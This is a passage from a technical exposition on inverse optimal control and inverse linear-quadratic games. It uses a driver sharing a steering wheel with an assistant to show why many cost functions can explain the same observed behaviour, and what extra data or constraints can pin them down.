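A driver with q = 0 does not mind the offset at all and steers only because of a further assumption, that the car must eventually come to rest in the middle. If the driver did nothing while the assistant carried out its plan, the offset would be x₀(eᵗ + e^(−t))/2, which grows without limit because the plan relies on the driver's correction. The recorded steering is the least effort that prevents this growth.

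Molloy and colleagues tested their two residual methods on a simulated game based on a model of birds avoiding a mid-air collision. Two players fly through three-dimensional space, and each tries to stay close to a straight line, accelerate as little as possible and keep away from the other. The state has 12 components, and each player's cost has seven weights. Each player's cost depends on the other's flight because it includes the distance between them, but the inverse problem for one player treats the other's recorded flight as data.

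One method allows error in both conditions, and it recovered the weights to within 0.05%. The other enforces the costate equation exactly and checks the input condition only at selected times. It recovered the weights to within 0.17% from as few as three of these times, but fewer than three did not determine a unique set of weights. In both cases the record was an exact equilibrium of the model used to fit it. Molloy and colleagues leave noisy records and wrong models as open problems.

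*Trustworthiness of Optimality Condition Violation in Inverse Optimal Control Methods* (2024) concludes that residual-based methods cannot validate a model of agents whose behaviour is unknown, so with real people, a small residual would not show that the game model is right. The paper gives the example of two people steering mobile robots around each other.

### The feedback method

If the assistant instead follows a feedback strategy, the driver chooses a gain k₁ while expecting the assistant to keep to its own gain k₂, whatever the offset turns out to be. For a general slope a and effort weight r, the driver's total cost is

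J₁(k₁) = x₀² (q + r k₁² + s k₂²) / (2(k₁ + k₂ − a)),

provided that the two gains together are larger than a. Setting the derivative with respect to k₁ to zero, with k₂ held fixed, gives

2r k₁(k₁ + k₂ − a) = q + r k₁² + s k₂²,

which rearranges to

q + s k₂² = r k₁(k₁ + 2k₂ − 2a).

With a, r and both gains equal to 1, the right side is 1 × (1 + 2 − 2) = 1, so q + s = 1. If the driver is indifferent to the assistant's effort, s = 0 and q = 1. We cannot tell from the recorded behaviour alone how the total is split between q and s.

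The feedback estimate differs from the open-loop one because an assistant that reacts with a gain of 1 would cancel the drift even if the driver stopped steering. The car would then stay at its initial offset. The driver's steering only brings the car back to the middle and reduces the assistant's effort, so it makes sense only if the driver cares about the offset or that effort.

| How the analyst treats the assistant | Estimated q | Predicted gain with the assistant switched off |
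|---|---|---|
| leaves it out | −1 | 1 |
| as a plan fixed in advance | 0 | 2 |
| as a rule that reacts to the offset, with s = 0 | 1 | 2.41 |

All three estimates come from the same record. The last column uses the single-agent formula k = a + √(a² + q). With a gain of 1, the car would stay at its initial offset, while the other two gains would bring it back at different speeds. Switching the assistant off could therefore help show which estimate is right, as long as the driver's weights stay the same and the driver has time to adapt. Without such a test, the analyst has to assume the answer. Inga and colleagues accordingly treat knowing the kind of equilibrium as necessary for solving an inverse game.

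The feedback method has two steps. The analyst first estimates the gains from the recorded states and inputs, usually by least squares. For the driver, this means choosing the k₁ that minimizes the sum of (u₁ + k₁x)² over the record. This step requires a separate record of each agent's input, because from the total torque on the wheel the analyst could estimate only the sum k₁ + k₂.

The second step turns the gains into weights. Let P₁x² be the cost the driver still has to pay from offset x onwards. At an equilibrium,

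r k₁ = P₁

2(k₁ + k₂ − a)P₁ = q + r k₁² + s k₂².

The left side of the second equation is the rate at which the remaining cost falls as the car returns to the middle, for x = 1, and the right side is the rate at which the driver pays it. Eliminating P₁ gives the formula above. With several states, the numbers become matrices and the conditions become

Kᵢ = Rᵢᵢ⁻¹BᵢᵀPᵢ

FᵀPᵢ + PᵢF + Qᵢ + Σⱼ KⱼᵀRᵢⱼKⱼ = 0,

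where F = A − Σⱼ BⱼKⱼ describes the motion when everybody steers. A and Bⱼ come from the dynamics, Qᵢ holds agent i's weights on the state, and Rᵢⱼ holds its weights on agent j's input. These are the coupled Riccati equations. An engineer who wants to compute the equilibrium from known costs has to solve them together, because each agent's gain depends on its own P and affects everybody else's.

The inverse problem is easier because the analyst already has the gains from the first step. F is then a known matrix, so the only unknowns in agent i's equations are that agent's weights and Pᵢ, which all appear linearly. In *Solution Sets for Inverse Non-Cooperative Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, Inga, Bischoff and colleagues rearrange the equations this way to find all the cost functions that lead to the same equilibrium. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025) applies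 the same two steps to games with random noise.

Kumar and Reddy point out that, because of this separation, any admissible cost function for one agent can be paired with any admissible cost function for the other. Once the analyst knows how the assistant steers, learning why it steers that way does not narrow down the driver's weights.

Errors in the gains carry over to the weights. In the car example with s = 0, overestimating either gain by 10% raises the estimate of q by about 20%. Some pairs of gains also can't be explained by any nonnegative weights. If the driver steers with a gain of 1 and the assistant with a gain of 0.25, the car still returns to the middle, but q + s k₂² is −0.5, so at least one of the weights must be negative. *The Inverse Problem of Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2022) addresses when a set of strategies can be a Nash equilibrium in general. It replaces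 the coupled Riccati equations with a less redundant condition on frequencies, the Kalman equation.

### When the machine's strategy is known

Engineers who built the assistant do not need to estimate its gain. They can substitute u₂ = −k₂x into the dynamics and into the driver's cost, which become

dx/dt = (a − k₂)x + u₁

J₁ = ∫ ((q + s k₂²)x² + r u₁²) dt.

Only the driver's input remains, so this is an ordinary inverse optimal control problem. The example reduces to the flat road, dx/dt = u₁, where the driver's gain of 1 gives q + s = 1² = 1. Any method for estimating one person's cost function now applies, including bilevel search. Inga and colleagues make the same substitution for any number of players, rewriting the dynamics and each basis function from one player's point of view.

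The estimate requires only that the driver's steering be the best response to what the assistant actually does, a weaker condition than a full Nash equilibrium. The assistant itself need not be optimal, and an engineer may have tuned its gain by hand with no cost function in mind. This simplifies the problem considerably for someone designing a machine to work with a person, because the designer controls the machine's side of the game.

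The analyst has to substitute the assistant's rule, though, not just its recorded input. Substituting the recorded input −x₀e^(−t) as a function of time treats the assistant as following the fixed plan again, and gives q = 0. The rule and the record give the same values along the observed path, but only the rule specifies how the assistant would respond to offsets that never occurred.

A more capable assistant may adjust its gain to the driver's recent behaviour. Its response then depends on more than the offset, so the analyst has to add whatever the assistant stores about that behaviour to the state. The calculation also assumes that the driver knows the assistant's rule, but a driver new to the car may expect much more or much less help than the assistant gives.

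### Likelihood and repeated correction

The maximum-entropy model, in which lower-cost trajectories are more probable, extends to games. Inga and colleagues give each player a probability distribution in which the probability of a joint trajectory is proportional to e^(−Jᵢ), where Jᵢ is that player's cost, and choose the cost weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. For feedback strategies, they first estimate the other players' gains and substitute them into the dynamics. They replace the cost with a quadratic approximation around the recorded trajectories to avoid integrating over every possible trajectory.

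Inga and colleagues prove that their estimates are unbiased in the sense that, under the model, trajectories drawn with the estimated weights have the same expected cost, by the players' true cost functions, as trajectories drawn with the true weights. The estimated weights themselves may still be wrong.

Their simulation of the ball and beam shows how wrong the estimated weights can be. In a linear version of the game with feedback strategies and no measurement noise, the method estimated the first player's weight on the beam's angle as −0.375 and the second player's weight on the ball's position as 0.531. The true value of both was 1. The trajectories computed from the estimated weights still differed from the true ones by no more than about 3% of their peak values. A machine could use such an estimate to predict the game it came from, but would be mistaken about whether the first player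 wants the beam level.

Noise increased the errors more for feedback strategies than for cooperative players, who minimised a joint cost. When the noise had a hundredth of the signal's power, the largest error in the states was 30% of the peak for feedback strategies and 1.5% for cooperative players. Inga and colleagues suggest that the errors grow with the number of separate likelihood estimates, and a noncooperative game needs one for each player.

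Martirosyan and Cao (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Linear-quadratic Dynamic Non-cooperative Games*, use repeated correction instead. They assume the gains are already available, fix the weights on the inputs, and start from a guess of each agent's weights on the state. The algorithm computes the cost each agent would incur under its guessed weights if every agent kept to the observed gains. It then computes the best gain for each agent given those costs, and raises the weights on the state by an amount that depends on how far this gain is from the observed one. It repeats these steps until the weights stop changing.

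In a one-state, discrete-time example, suppose that after substituting the assistant's gain, the offset at the next step is x + u₁, and the driver steers with a gain of 0.5 and has an effort weight of 1. The correct q is 0.5. If the guess is q = 0, the cost still to come is x²/3, for which the best gain would be 0.25. With the largest step size Martirosyan and Cao allow, the correction raises q to 0.083. After ten rounds q is only about 0.30, because the corrections shrink with the square of the remaining error. The corrections are also never negative, so in a one-state game the initial guess must be below the correct q.

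When the dynamics are known, solving the Riccati equation for q directly would be quicker. But Martirosyan and Cao can also run the iterative approach without knowing the dynamics, by using sampled trajectories in place of the matrices A and B. *Inverse Linear-quadratic Nonzero-sum Differential Games* (2023) treats the continuous-time case and lets the players' inputs affect the system in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Non-Cooperative Linear-Quadratic Output-feedback Differential Games* (2024) covers players who respond to measured outputs instead of the full state. Its method can work without the dynamics if the analyst can apply inputs to the system and collect the resulting trajectories.

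Martirosyan and Cao look for an equivalent game, one with the same dynamics and the observed equilibrium, and show that there can be infinitely many. A designer who wants a cost function that produces some desired behaviour can use any of them, but someone trying to learn what a driver cares about needs a reason to prefer one over the rest.

### Nonlinear systems

A real car does not respond in proportion to the steering at every speed, and a driver's best response to the offset may not be a fixed multiple of it. Karg and colleagues extend the feedback method to such cases. In place of P₁x² they use a value function Vᵢ(x), the cost agent i still has to pay from state x onwards when everybody follows the equilibrium. It satisfies a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation,

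0 = (∂Vᵢ/∂x)(f + Σⱼ Gⱼμⱼ) + Σⱼ μⱼᵀRᵢⱼμⱼ + Qᵢ(x),

where μⱼ is agent j's strategy, Gⱼ describes how its input affects the system, f is the motion without any inputs, and Qᵢ(x) is the part of the cost that depends on the state. As in the linear case, the equation says that the remaining cost falls at the rate at which the agent pays it.

The analyst first fits each agent's strategy to the record, again by least squares. Substituting the fitted strategies into the equations leaves each equation with only one agent's unknown weights. Because the equations must hold in every state, the analyst can evaluate them at as many states as necessary, including states the agents never visited, and solve the resulting linear equations for the weights. This assumes that the fitted strategies are also correct in the unvisited states.

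Karg and colleagues tested the method on a simulated game with two players and two state variables. The offline version, which uses the whole record, took 2.22 seconds and found weights that reproduced the players' behaviour almost exactly, though they differed from the weights used to generate it. An online version updates its estimates as measurements arrive, and these settled after about six seconds. To give the online version varied enough data, the simulation moved the system to a new starting state every two seconds. An experimenter can't do this with a driver in traffic, so the driving itself would have to provide the variety.

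They then tested an incomplete model by adding a term in the fourth power of the first state variable to one player's cost, but not to the list of basis functions. The fitted strategies were still exact, because the first step does not use the cost function. But the second step gave that player weights of −3.568 and −5.509 on two of the three basis functions, where the true values were 2 and 0, and the equilibrium computed from the estimates did not even follow the same trends as the recorded behaviour. The online estimates varied widely and at times put a negative weight on effort. A machine that only needed to predict this player's inputs in the same game would have done better to use the fitted strategy than the estimated cost function.

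Missing basis functions for the value function did less harm. They made the fitted strategy inexact, but Karg and colleagues prove that its error stays bounded. No such bound is available in general for a gap in the cost function. They recommend choosing the cost terms after fitting the strategies, so that the equations have a solution. This protects the prediction, but terms chosen to make the equations solvable give no independent reason to think that the person cares about them.

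## Why many cost functions fit the same behaviour

Suppose the analyst knows the dynamics exactly, measures the offset and both inputs without error, and watches a driver who steers optimally for one fixed cost function. Let q be the driver's weight on the offset and s the weight on the assistant's steering, with the weight on the driver's own steering set to 1. On the steep road, where dx/dt = x + u₁ + u₂ and both agents steer with a gain of 1, even these ideal observations give only one equation for the two unknown weights, q + s = 1.

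A driver with (q, s) = (1, 0) wants the car in the middle and doesn't care how hard the assistant works. A driver with (0.5, 0.5) minds the offset half as much but also dislikes the assistant's tug on the wheel, which stops once the car is back in the middle. Both drivers steer with a gain of 1, so an observer can't tell them apart from any record made with this assistant, however long.

The two drivers would steer differently if engineers raised the assistant's gain to 2. Each driver's best response would then be k₁ = −1 + √(1 + q + 4s), which is 0.41 for the first and 0.87 for the second. A third driver, who dislikes the assistant's steering but doesn't care about the offset, would steer harder than before.

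| Driver's weights (q, s) | Gain with the original assistant | Gain on a flatter road (a = 0.5), same assistant | Gain on the original road, assistant's gain raised to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.62 | 1.24 |

All three drivers still behave alike on the flatter road. As long as the assistant's gain stays at 1, the driver's steering depends on q and s only through their sum, whatever the slope. An engineer can therefore use any of these cost functions to predict how the driver will handle a new road, but needs the driver's true cost function to redesign the assistant.

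### Which ambiguities matter

In both cases, multiplying all the costs by the same positive number does not change the predictions of how a perfect optimiser steers, on any road or with any assistant. It does change the predictions if the model assumes that people make random mistakes, and make fewer of them when more is at stake.

Some terms in a cost function can have any weight without changing the best way to steer, because nothing the driver does can change their total. One example is the product of the offset and its rate of change, x · dx/dt. Over any drive that ends at zero offset, it adds up to −x₀²/2, where x₀ is the starting offset. In a car model whose state includes both the offset and the sideways speed, the product of those two variables is such a term on every road, because the sideways speed is always the rate of change of the offset.

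The same ingredient can cause errors if the modeller writes it in terms of the input. Suppose a driver steers alone on the crowned road, where a = 0.5 and dx/dt = 0.5x + u. A driver who minimises 2x² + u² steers with a gain of 2. So does a driver who minimises 2.5x² + xu + u², because the costs differ only by 0.5x² + xu, which equals x · dx/dt, the rate of change of x²/2. On the dished road, where a = −0.5, the same difference equals x · dx/dt + x², and the extra x² adds 1 to the weight on the offset. The first driver now steers with a gain of 1 and the second with a gain of 1.30.

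Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how general this problem is. They consider a person who moves between a finite number of states and chooses actions partly at random, favouring those with higher long-run reward. Such a person maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of the choice, a measure of how random it is, and discounts the future by a factor γ per step. If π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, then every reward function that produces this behaviour has the form

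f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over the possible next states, and v can be any function of the state at all. Whichever v the analyst picks turns out to be the person's value function, meaning the total reward the person can expect from each state onwards. The behaviour contains no direct information about it.

Counting the unknowns makes the result plausible. Suppose a car can be left of the lane, in the middle or to the right, and the driver can steer left, steer right or go straight. There are nine unknown rewards, one for each combination of position and action. Observing the driver gives three probabilities for each position, but these add up to 1, so only six of the nine probabilities are independent. That leaves three free numbers, one for each position, which are the values v.

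The steering example with xu is a small instance of the same problem. The analyst cannot tell whether the driver dislikes an action for its own sake or for where it leads, because in a fixed environment the action's consequences never change. Cao and colleagues describe separating immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning. They explain why it matters by citing the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. Lucas argued that people's decision rules are their best responses to their circumstances, so a change of policy changes the rules too, and a model that merely reproduces the old decisions will fail. The same applies when an assistant alters its own steering, because this changes the driver's circumstances and therefore the driver's decisions.

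### What the record must contain

If a driver follows a linear rule, we can learn at most the driver's gain from a record, and some records are not enough even for that. In the one-state car, a single moment with a nonzero offset x is enough to calculate the gain, since k = −u/x. But if the car starts in the middle and stays there, the driver never corrects anything, so every gain fits.

When the state has more than one variable, the car has to move in more than one way for the record to identify the weights. Suppose the state consists of the offset x and the sideways speed v, the steering u sets the sideways acceleration, and the driver minimises ∫ (q₁x² + q₂v² + u²) dt. A driver with weights (q₁, q₂) = (4, 5) steers by u = −2x − 3v, and a driver with weights (1, 2) steers by u = −x − 2v. If the car starts one metre off the middle and is moving back at one metre per second, both rules produce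 the same drive, x = e^(−t). Throughout this drive v equals −x, so the record shows only the difference between a driver's two gains, which is 1 for both drivers. If the car instead starts one metre off and at rest, the first driver steers twice as hard as the second at first, so the record distinguishes them.

Engineers call this requirement excitation. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (Günther, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026) requires the matrix ∫ x xᵀ dt, averaged over all recordings, to be positive definite. This means that no fixed combination of the state variables may stay at zero throughout the recordings. In the drive above, x + v stayed at zero. If the condition holds and the data are exact, least squares recovers each agent's gain exactly.

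For the open-loop methods, which don't compute a gain as an intermediate step, Molloy and colleagues derive uniqueness conditions that apply directly to the weights. They fix one weight at 1 and use a square matrix to collect the constraints that the recording places on the others. If this matrix has full rank, the weights are unique. The condition fails when the recording is too short, the system stays still, or the analyst checks the equations at too few moments.

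An example from Molloy and colleagues shows how little a rank condition can guarantee in practice. A single agent on the flat road, dx/dt = u, starts at an offset of 1 and minimises u² + 5x² + 2xu over three seconds. Here xu equals x · dx/dt, so its total depends only on where the car ends up, and the third term acts as a small penalty on the final offset. The method that allows errors in both optimality conditions cannot determine the weight on xu, because a change in the costate can compensate for any change in it. The method that enforces the costate equation also requires the costate to be zero at the end of the drive, when no future cost remains. This extra requirement makes the weights unique, and Molloy and colleagues recover all of them from just two moments, the start and the end.

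By the end of the three seconds, though, an initial offset of one metre has shrunk to about 1.7 millimetres. That weight can be inferred only from how the agent steers over the last few millimetres. An exact simulated record includes this detail, but a camera watching a real car would not pick it up.

Sometimes more data cannot help. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) deals with an agent who plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. In one case, the analyst knows the quadratic weights and wants to find the linear ones, which shift the target. The first action is then a known multiple of the state plus a constant, and the linear weights affect only the constant. Because the constant is the same in every state, visiting more states adds no new equations. For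 a car with two state variables and one input, the constant is one number, but there are three linear weights to find. If only the linear weights on the state are unknown, or only those on the input, the answer is unique when the matrix that maps the unknown weights to the constant has full column rank. Finding the quadratic weights instead means solving polynomial equations, which may have finitely many solutions or a continuous range of them.

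### The solution set of a game

Once the analyst has the gains of everyone involved, the remaining ambiguity is a matter of linear algebra. For the car, let the weight on the driver's own steering be r instead of 1. The equilibrium condition becomes q − r + s = 0, which is the same as

[1  −1  1] (q, r, s)ᵀ = 0.

The solutions form a plane through the origin in the three-dimensional space of weights. This plane is the kernel of the matrix, the set of all vectors that the matrix maps to zero. Most of the plane describes implausible drivers, such as one who enjoys steering effort. Requiring q and r to be positive and s to be non-negative leaves a wedge of the plane, and fixing r = 1 reduces that wedge to the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), where the drivers in the table lie.

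Inga and colleagues carry this over to any number of players, states and inputs, provided that the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. They list all of player i's weights in a vector θᵢ and use the gains to build a matrix Mᵢ such that the observed gains are an equilibrium exactly when

Mᵢθᵢ = 0

for every player. Player i's solution set is the kernel of Mᵢ intersected with the admissible weights. If θᵢ has L entries, the weights are unique up to scale when the rank of Mᵢ is L − 1, since the kernel is then a single line through the origin and moving along it only rescales the cost. The matrix for the car has rank 1 and L is 3, so the condition fails by one.

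If the modeller leaves all the weights free, behaviour in a game of this type never determines them uniquely up to scale. With n state variables and mᵢ inputs for player i, the matrix has n × mᵢ rows, so it supplies at most that many equations. There are always more unknowns than equations, because a full quadratic cost also includes weights on products of different state variables and on the other players' inputs. Kumar and Reddy's count implies that the kernel has at least two dimensions in any game with two or more players. Some of the ambiguity beyond scale may be harmless.

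Günther and colleagues analyse a case almost identical to the car example. Two players act on one state variable, which drifts exactly as the car does on the steep road. The game also has random noise that grows with the state and both inputs, a common way to represent the variability of human movement. The first player's true weights are 2 on the state, 1 on their own input and 0.5 on the other player's, and the second player's are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Least squares recovered the equilibrium gains of 1.3515 and 1.2080 exactly from 20 simulated recordings.

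Each player's solution set is again part of a plane. If the first player's weight on their own input is fixed at 1, the published plane allows any weight on the state from just above 0 to about 2.73. Günther and colleagues drew 1,000 admissible sets of weights for each player, excluding the true ones, and paired every set for the first player with every set for the second. All million pairs satisfied the equilibrium conditions to within 2.5 × 10⁻¹², which is rounding error.

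Because the conditions for the two players are separate, 2,000 checks would have covered all the million combinations. The result still confirms the algebra under ideal conditions. It also shows that noise does not remove the ambiguity by pushing the system into more states. Noise of this kind can make the gains easier to estimate, but in this example the gains were already exact, and the ambiguity arose in inferring the cost functions from them.

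Imperfect measurements change the estimated solution set. Inga and colleagues added noise to simulated recordings of a three-player game, estimated the gains, and computed each player's kernel from those estimates. The estimated kernels differed from the true ones at every noise level. The weights they chose still described the recorded motion adequately, and at the lowest noise level the largest error in the states was 1.4% of the peak. A small error in the estimated gains can therefore exclude the true weights from the estimated set without any obvious sign in the trajectories.

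### Physical constraints can enlarge the set

Kumar and Reddy study descriptor systems, in which some relations hold instantly instead of developing over time. In their example, a driver and an automation unit both apply torque to one steering column. The state consists of the lane error, the heading error and the steering angle, but the steering angle has no dynamics of its own. At every moment it equals the total torque divided by the column's stiffness.

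Such a constraint leaves the analyst with fewer equations. A driver's cost in this example has eight weights, six for the squares and products of the three state variables and two for the torques. If all three state variables had their own dynamics, the observed gains would supply up to three equations, and the kernel would have at least five dimensions. Only two of the variables do, so there are at most two equations and the kernel has at least six dimensions. Because both dimension counts are lower bounds, descriptor dynamics can enlarge the solution set but may not always do so.

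In the simulation, the true costs led to a single equilibrium, and Kumar and Reddy computed one set of weights consistent with it. These weights included a negative weight on the driver's heading error, where the true weight was positive, and allowed a second equilibrium that the true costs did not. With torques written in terms of the lane and heading errors alone, the driver in the observed equilibrium corrects with about 2.0 newton-metres per radian of heading error and the automation with 9.5. In the second equilibrium, the driver corrects with 7.2 and the automation pushes in the wrong direction with 2.5.

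Multiple equilibria add a difficulty that single-agent problems of this type do not have. A cost function from the solution set makes the observed behaviour an equilibrium, but not necessarily the only one. An engineer who solves the game with the estimated weights may find a different equilibrium, and so mispredict behaviour even in the conditions that produced the data.

### Fewer weights and tighter signs

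The simplest way to shrink the set of matching cost functions is to allow fewer terms. In the car example, a modeller who assumes that drivers do not mind the assistant's steering sets s = 0 and gets q = 1. Inga and colleagues give a larger example in which two players push the same object, whose state is its position and speed. They omit each player's weights on the other's input and on the product of position and speed, which leaves three weights per player and two equations. The kernel is a line, and the estimated weights for the first player have the true proportions, 1 : 2 : 1.

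The product of position and speed can be left out safely because it doesn't affect the behaviour. Leaving out the weight on the other player's input assumes that the person gives that input no weight. If this assumption is wrong, the remaining weights will be wrong too, and the error won't show up in the fit. For example, a driver with true weights (0.5, 0.5) would be assigned weights (1, 0), and the engineer would expect a gain of 0.41 with the stronger assistant instead of 0.87.

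Even a correct restriction on the cost functions may not determine the weights. In the shared-steering example, the true costs contain no products of state variables, and Kumar and Reddy solved the problem again with that restriction. The game now had a single equilibrium, which matched the observed behaviour. But relative to the driver's weight on their own torque, the recovered weight on lane error was 0.32 instead of the true 0.5, and the recovered weight on heading error was 0.83 instead of 0.25. The recovered weights therefore suggest that the driver puts more weight on heading than on lane position, when the reverse is true. With five weights and only two equations, the weights could still vary in at least two dimensions besides overall scale.

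Sign constraints usually rule out some of the cost functions that fit the behaviour but still leave more than one. In the car example, requiring q and s to be nonnegative limits the driver's gain with the stronger assistant to between 0.41 and 1.24, a range that an engineer designing for this driver can at least plan for. The constraint assumes that the driver does not enjoy the assistant's activity, which may be false for a new owner showing the car to friends. Researchers also use different sign constraints. Günther and colleagues require positive weights on the state and on a player's own input, and nonnegative weights on the other player's input. Kumar and Reddy require only that a player's effective weight on their own input be positive, which allowed the negative weight on the heading error.

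### Watching the same person under different conditions

Observing behaviour in a second environment can distinguish cost functions that fit the same behaviour in the first. Suppose the analyst also observes the driver with the stronger assistant and measures a gain of 0.87. The equilibrium condition for k₂ = 2 is q + 4s = k₁(k₁ + 2), which gives q + 4s = 2.5. Since q + s = 1, the only solution is q = s = 0.5.

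How much a second environment helps depends on how it differs from the first. A different slope would add nothing, since the drivers in the table behave alike on every road as long as the assistant's gain stays the same. Raising that gain from 1 to 1.1 would distinguish the drivers in theory, but the gains of those with weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) would differ by only 0.05, which measurement error could easily hide. Switching the assistant off would increase the difference to 0.19, and doubling its gain would increase it to 0.46.

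Cao and colleagues prove a general version for a single person's reward. If the analyst observes behaviour under the same reward function with two discount factors, or with two sufficiently different dynamics, either no reward function fits both or the reward is determined up to an added constant, which does not affect any decision. In the example with three positions and three actions, there are six unknowns, the three values in each environment, and comparing the two sets of action probabilities gives nine equations. Cao and colleagues call the environments "value-distinguishing" when these equations leave only constants undetermined. They add that in practice the equations must also be well conditioned, so that small errors in the observed probabilities do not cause large errors in the reward. In the one-dimensional linear-quadratic problem they study, changing the discount factor is always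 enough.

The theorem even fixes the scale, which a perfect optimiser's behaviour never does. It can do so because Cao and colleagues assume that they know λ, the amount of randomness in the person's choices. How often the person picks a slightly worse action then indicates how much worse it is in absolute terms. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes no such assumption and leaves both scale and shift undetermined. It calls this ambiguity "representational" and treats it as superficial, unlike "experimental" ambiguity, which more environments can remove. If the observer can choose any environment, the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts who share a reward function but act in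 different environments.

A shared reward function is a stronger assumption in a game than it seems. If the analyst treats the assistant as part of the car, the driver's cost is (q + s k₂²)x² + u₁². The weight on x² is q + s with the original assistant and q + 4s with the stronger one. Unless s is zero, this cost changes with the assistant, and the theorem does not apply. The analyst has to keep the assistant's steering as a separate variable, as in the calculation above, and assume that q and s stay the same.

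The person must also have adapted fully to each environment. Suppose a driver with weights (1, 0) is used to the original assistant, and keeps steering with a gain of 1 for the first few days after an update raises the assistant's gain to 2. The two equations are then q + s = 1 and q + 4s = 3, which give q = 0.33 and s = 0.67. Because of habit, a driver who doesn't mind the assistant at all appears to mind it a great deal. The same error would arise if the weights had changed, for instance because the stronger assistant made the driver nervous.

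A third environment can reveal a false assumption. If the assistant's gain rises again to 3 and the driver still steers with a gain of 1, the new equation is q + 9s = 5, but the weights already inferred would make q + 9s equal 6.33. No cost function of this form fits all three observations, so at least one assumption is false. With only as many environments as unknown weights, the equations usually have a solution even when an assumption is false.

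### Deadlines

A deadline can take the place of a second environment. Cao and colleagues analyse tasks with a fixed number of steps. At the last step, an action's only future consequence is the reward for the final state. If the analyst knows that reward, they can infer from the person's last choice how the immediate rewards of the available actions compare within each state. They can infer how the states compare with one another from earlier choices, made when there is still time to move elsewhere. Together, these choices determine the reward up to a constant if the immediate reward does not change over time, the person can reach every state in the same number of steps, and different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different mixtures of states.

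The condition that every state be reachable in the same number of steps rules out systems that run in a fixed cycle. If a system always alternates between two groups of states, a modeller can add a bonus c to each state in one group and subtract c/γ from each state in the other without changing the person's behaviour. The modeller also needs many recordings, since each one shows the last step only once.

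For continuous-time problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and a fixed duration, *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) reduces the question of whether behaviour determines the cost to a single number computed from the problem, the conditioning index. If the index is positive, exact recordings determine the cost uniquely once its scale is fixed. The converse holds when the person's true cost puts a positive weight on every direction in which the state can vary. In that case, if the index is zero, some small change to the weights keeps them admissible and leaves the behaviour the same, so more than one cost fits the recordings.

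All these results require the analyst to know the length of the person's planning horizon. A driver on an open road has no obvious final moment and may be planning as far as the next bend or the exit. An analyst who assumes the wrong endpoint will mistake the driver's ordinary steering for the behaviour of someone running out of time.

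## What can be inferred when part of the behaviour or the goal is hidden

A roadside camera measures a car's position, with some error and only for a few seconds, but not how hard the driver turns the wheel. An analyst using the recording may also not know where the driver is trying to go. Each of these gaps limits what the analyst can infer, and some ambiguity would remain even with a complete and exact record.

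Suppose a person moves a cursor along a line on a screen with a joystick that sets the cursor's speed, so dx/dt = u, with x in centimetres. The person wants to bring the cursor to a target g and minimises

∫ (q(x − g)² + u²) dt.

The analyst knows neither q nor g. This is the flat-road problem with the target moved from 0 to g, so the best input is u = −√q (x − g). A cursor that starts at 0 then follows x = g(1 − e^(−√q t)). A person with (q, g) = (1, 4) and a person with (4, 2) both start at √q · g = 4 centimetres per second, although the second person has a nearer target and approaches it more urgently.

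| Time | Position for (1, 4) | Position for (4, 2) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 0.1 s | 0.381 cm | 0.363 cm | 0.018 cm |
| 1 s | 2.53 cm | 1.73 cm | 0.80 cm |

If the analyst records only the first instant, every pair with √q · g = 4 fits, including (16, 1). The pair (q, g) cannot be identified from such a record, even with a better sensor or a thousand repetitions, because the two people behave identically at that instant.

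Any longer stretch of exact data is enough to identify both numbers, because the person's rule is a straight line, u = √q · g − √q · x, and two points give its slope and height. After 0.1 seconds, however, the data determine the line poorly. If each position reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 cm, the analyst would have to average about 30 repetitions before the difference of 0.018 cm equalled two standard errors. After a full second, the difference is 16 times the error, and one reading is enough. If the recording began only after the cursor had come to rest, the analyst could infer where the target is but nothing about q.

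### Unmeasured states and inputs

The analyst doesn't need a record of the joystick input, because in the dynamics it equals the cursor's speed. In general, the analyst can reconstruct a hidden quantity if the dynamics relate it to something measured. However, reconstruction magnifies measurement errors. Two position readings taken 0.1 seconds apart, each with an error of 0.05 cm, give the speed only to within about 0.7 cm per second.

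Methods that minimise the optimality residual need a value for every state and input, so the analyst has to reconstruct the hidden ones first and estimate the weights afterwards. The first step then ignores a useful piece of information, the assumption that the movement serves some goal. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, combine the two steps by extending the constrained method from one person to open-loop games with several players. In the simplest case they minimise

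Σₜ ‖yₜ − h(xₜ)‖²

subject to the dynamics and to each player's optimality conditions. Here yₜ is the measurement at time t, and h(xₜ) is what an error-free sensor would read in state xₜ. If a sensor measures where cars are and which way they point but not how fast they go, h simply leaves out the speeds.

The constraints rule out trajectories that the cars could physically follow but that the drivers would not choose under any costs the model allows. Each driver's conditions also include the other cars' positions, so measuring one car gives some information about the others.

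Peters and colleagues give the search a good start by first fitting a trajectory to the measurements using only the dynamics. They then add the optimality conditions. They also make the weights sum to 1 and keep those on steering and acceleration positive, which excludes the all-zero cost function.

### Noisy measurements

Peters and colleagues tested the method on two simulated cars that had to reach goals on opposite sides of an open area without colliding. Each driver's cost had five terms: distance from the goal near the end of the drive, closeness to the other car, speed, turning rate and acceleration. They simulated 40 recordings, each of one 25-second encounter, at each of 22 noise levels, 880 in all, and estimated the terms' weights separately from each recording. They did this once with noisy measurements of every state and once with the speeds hidden.

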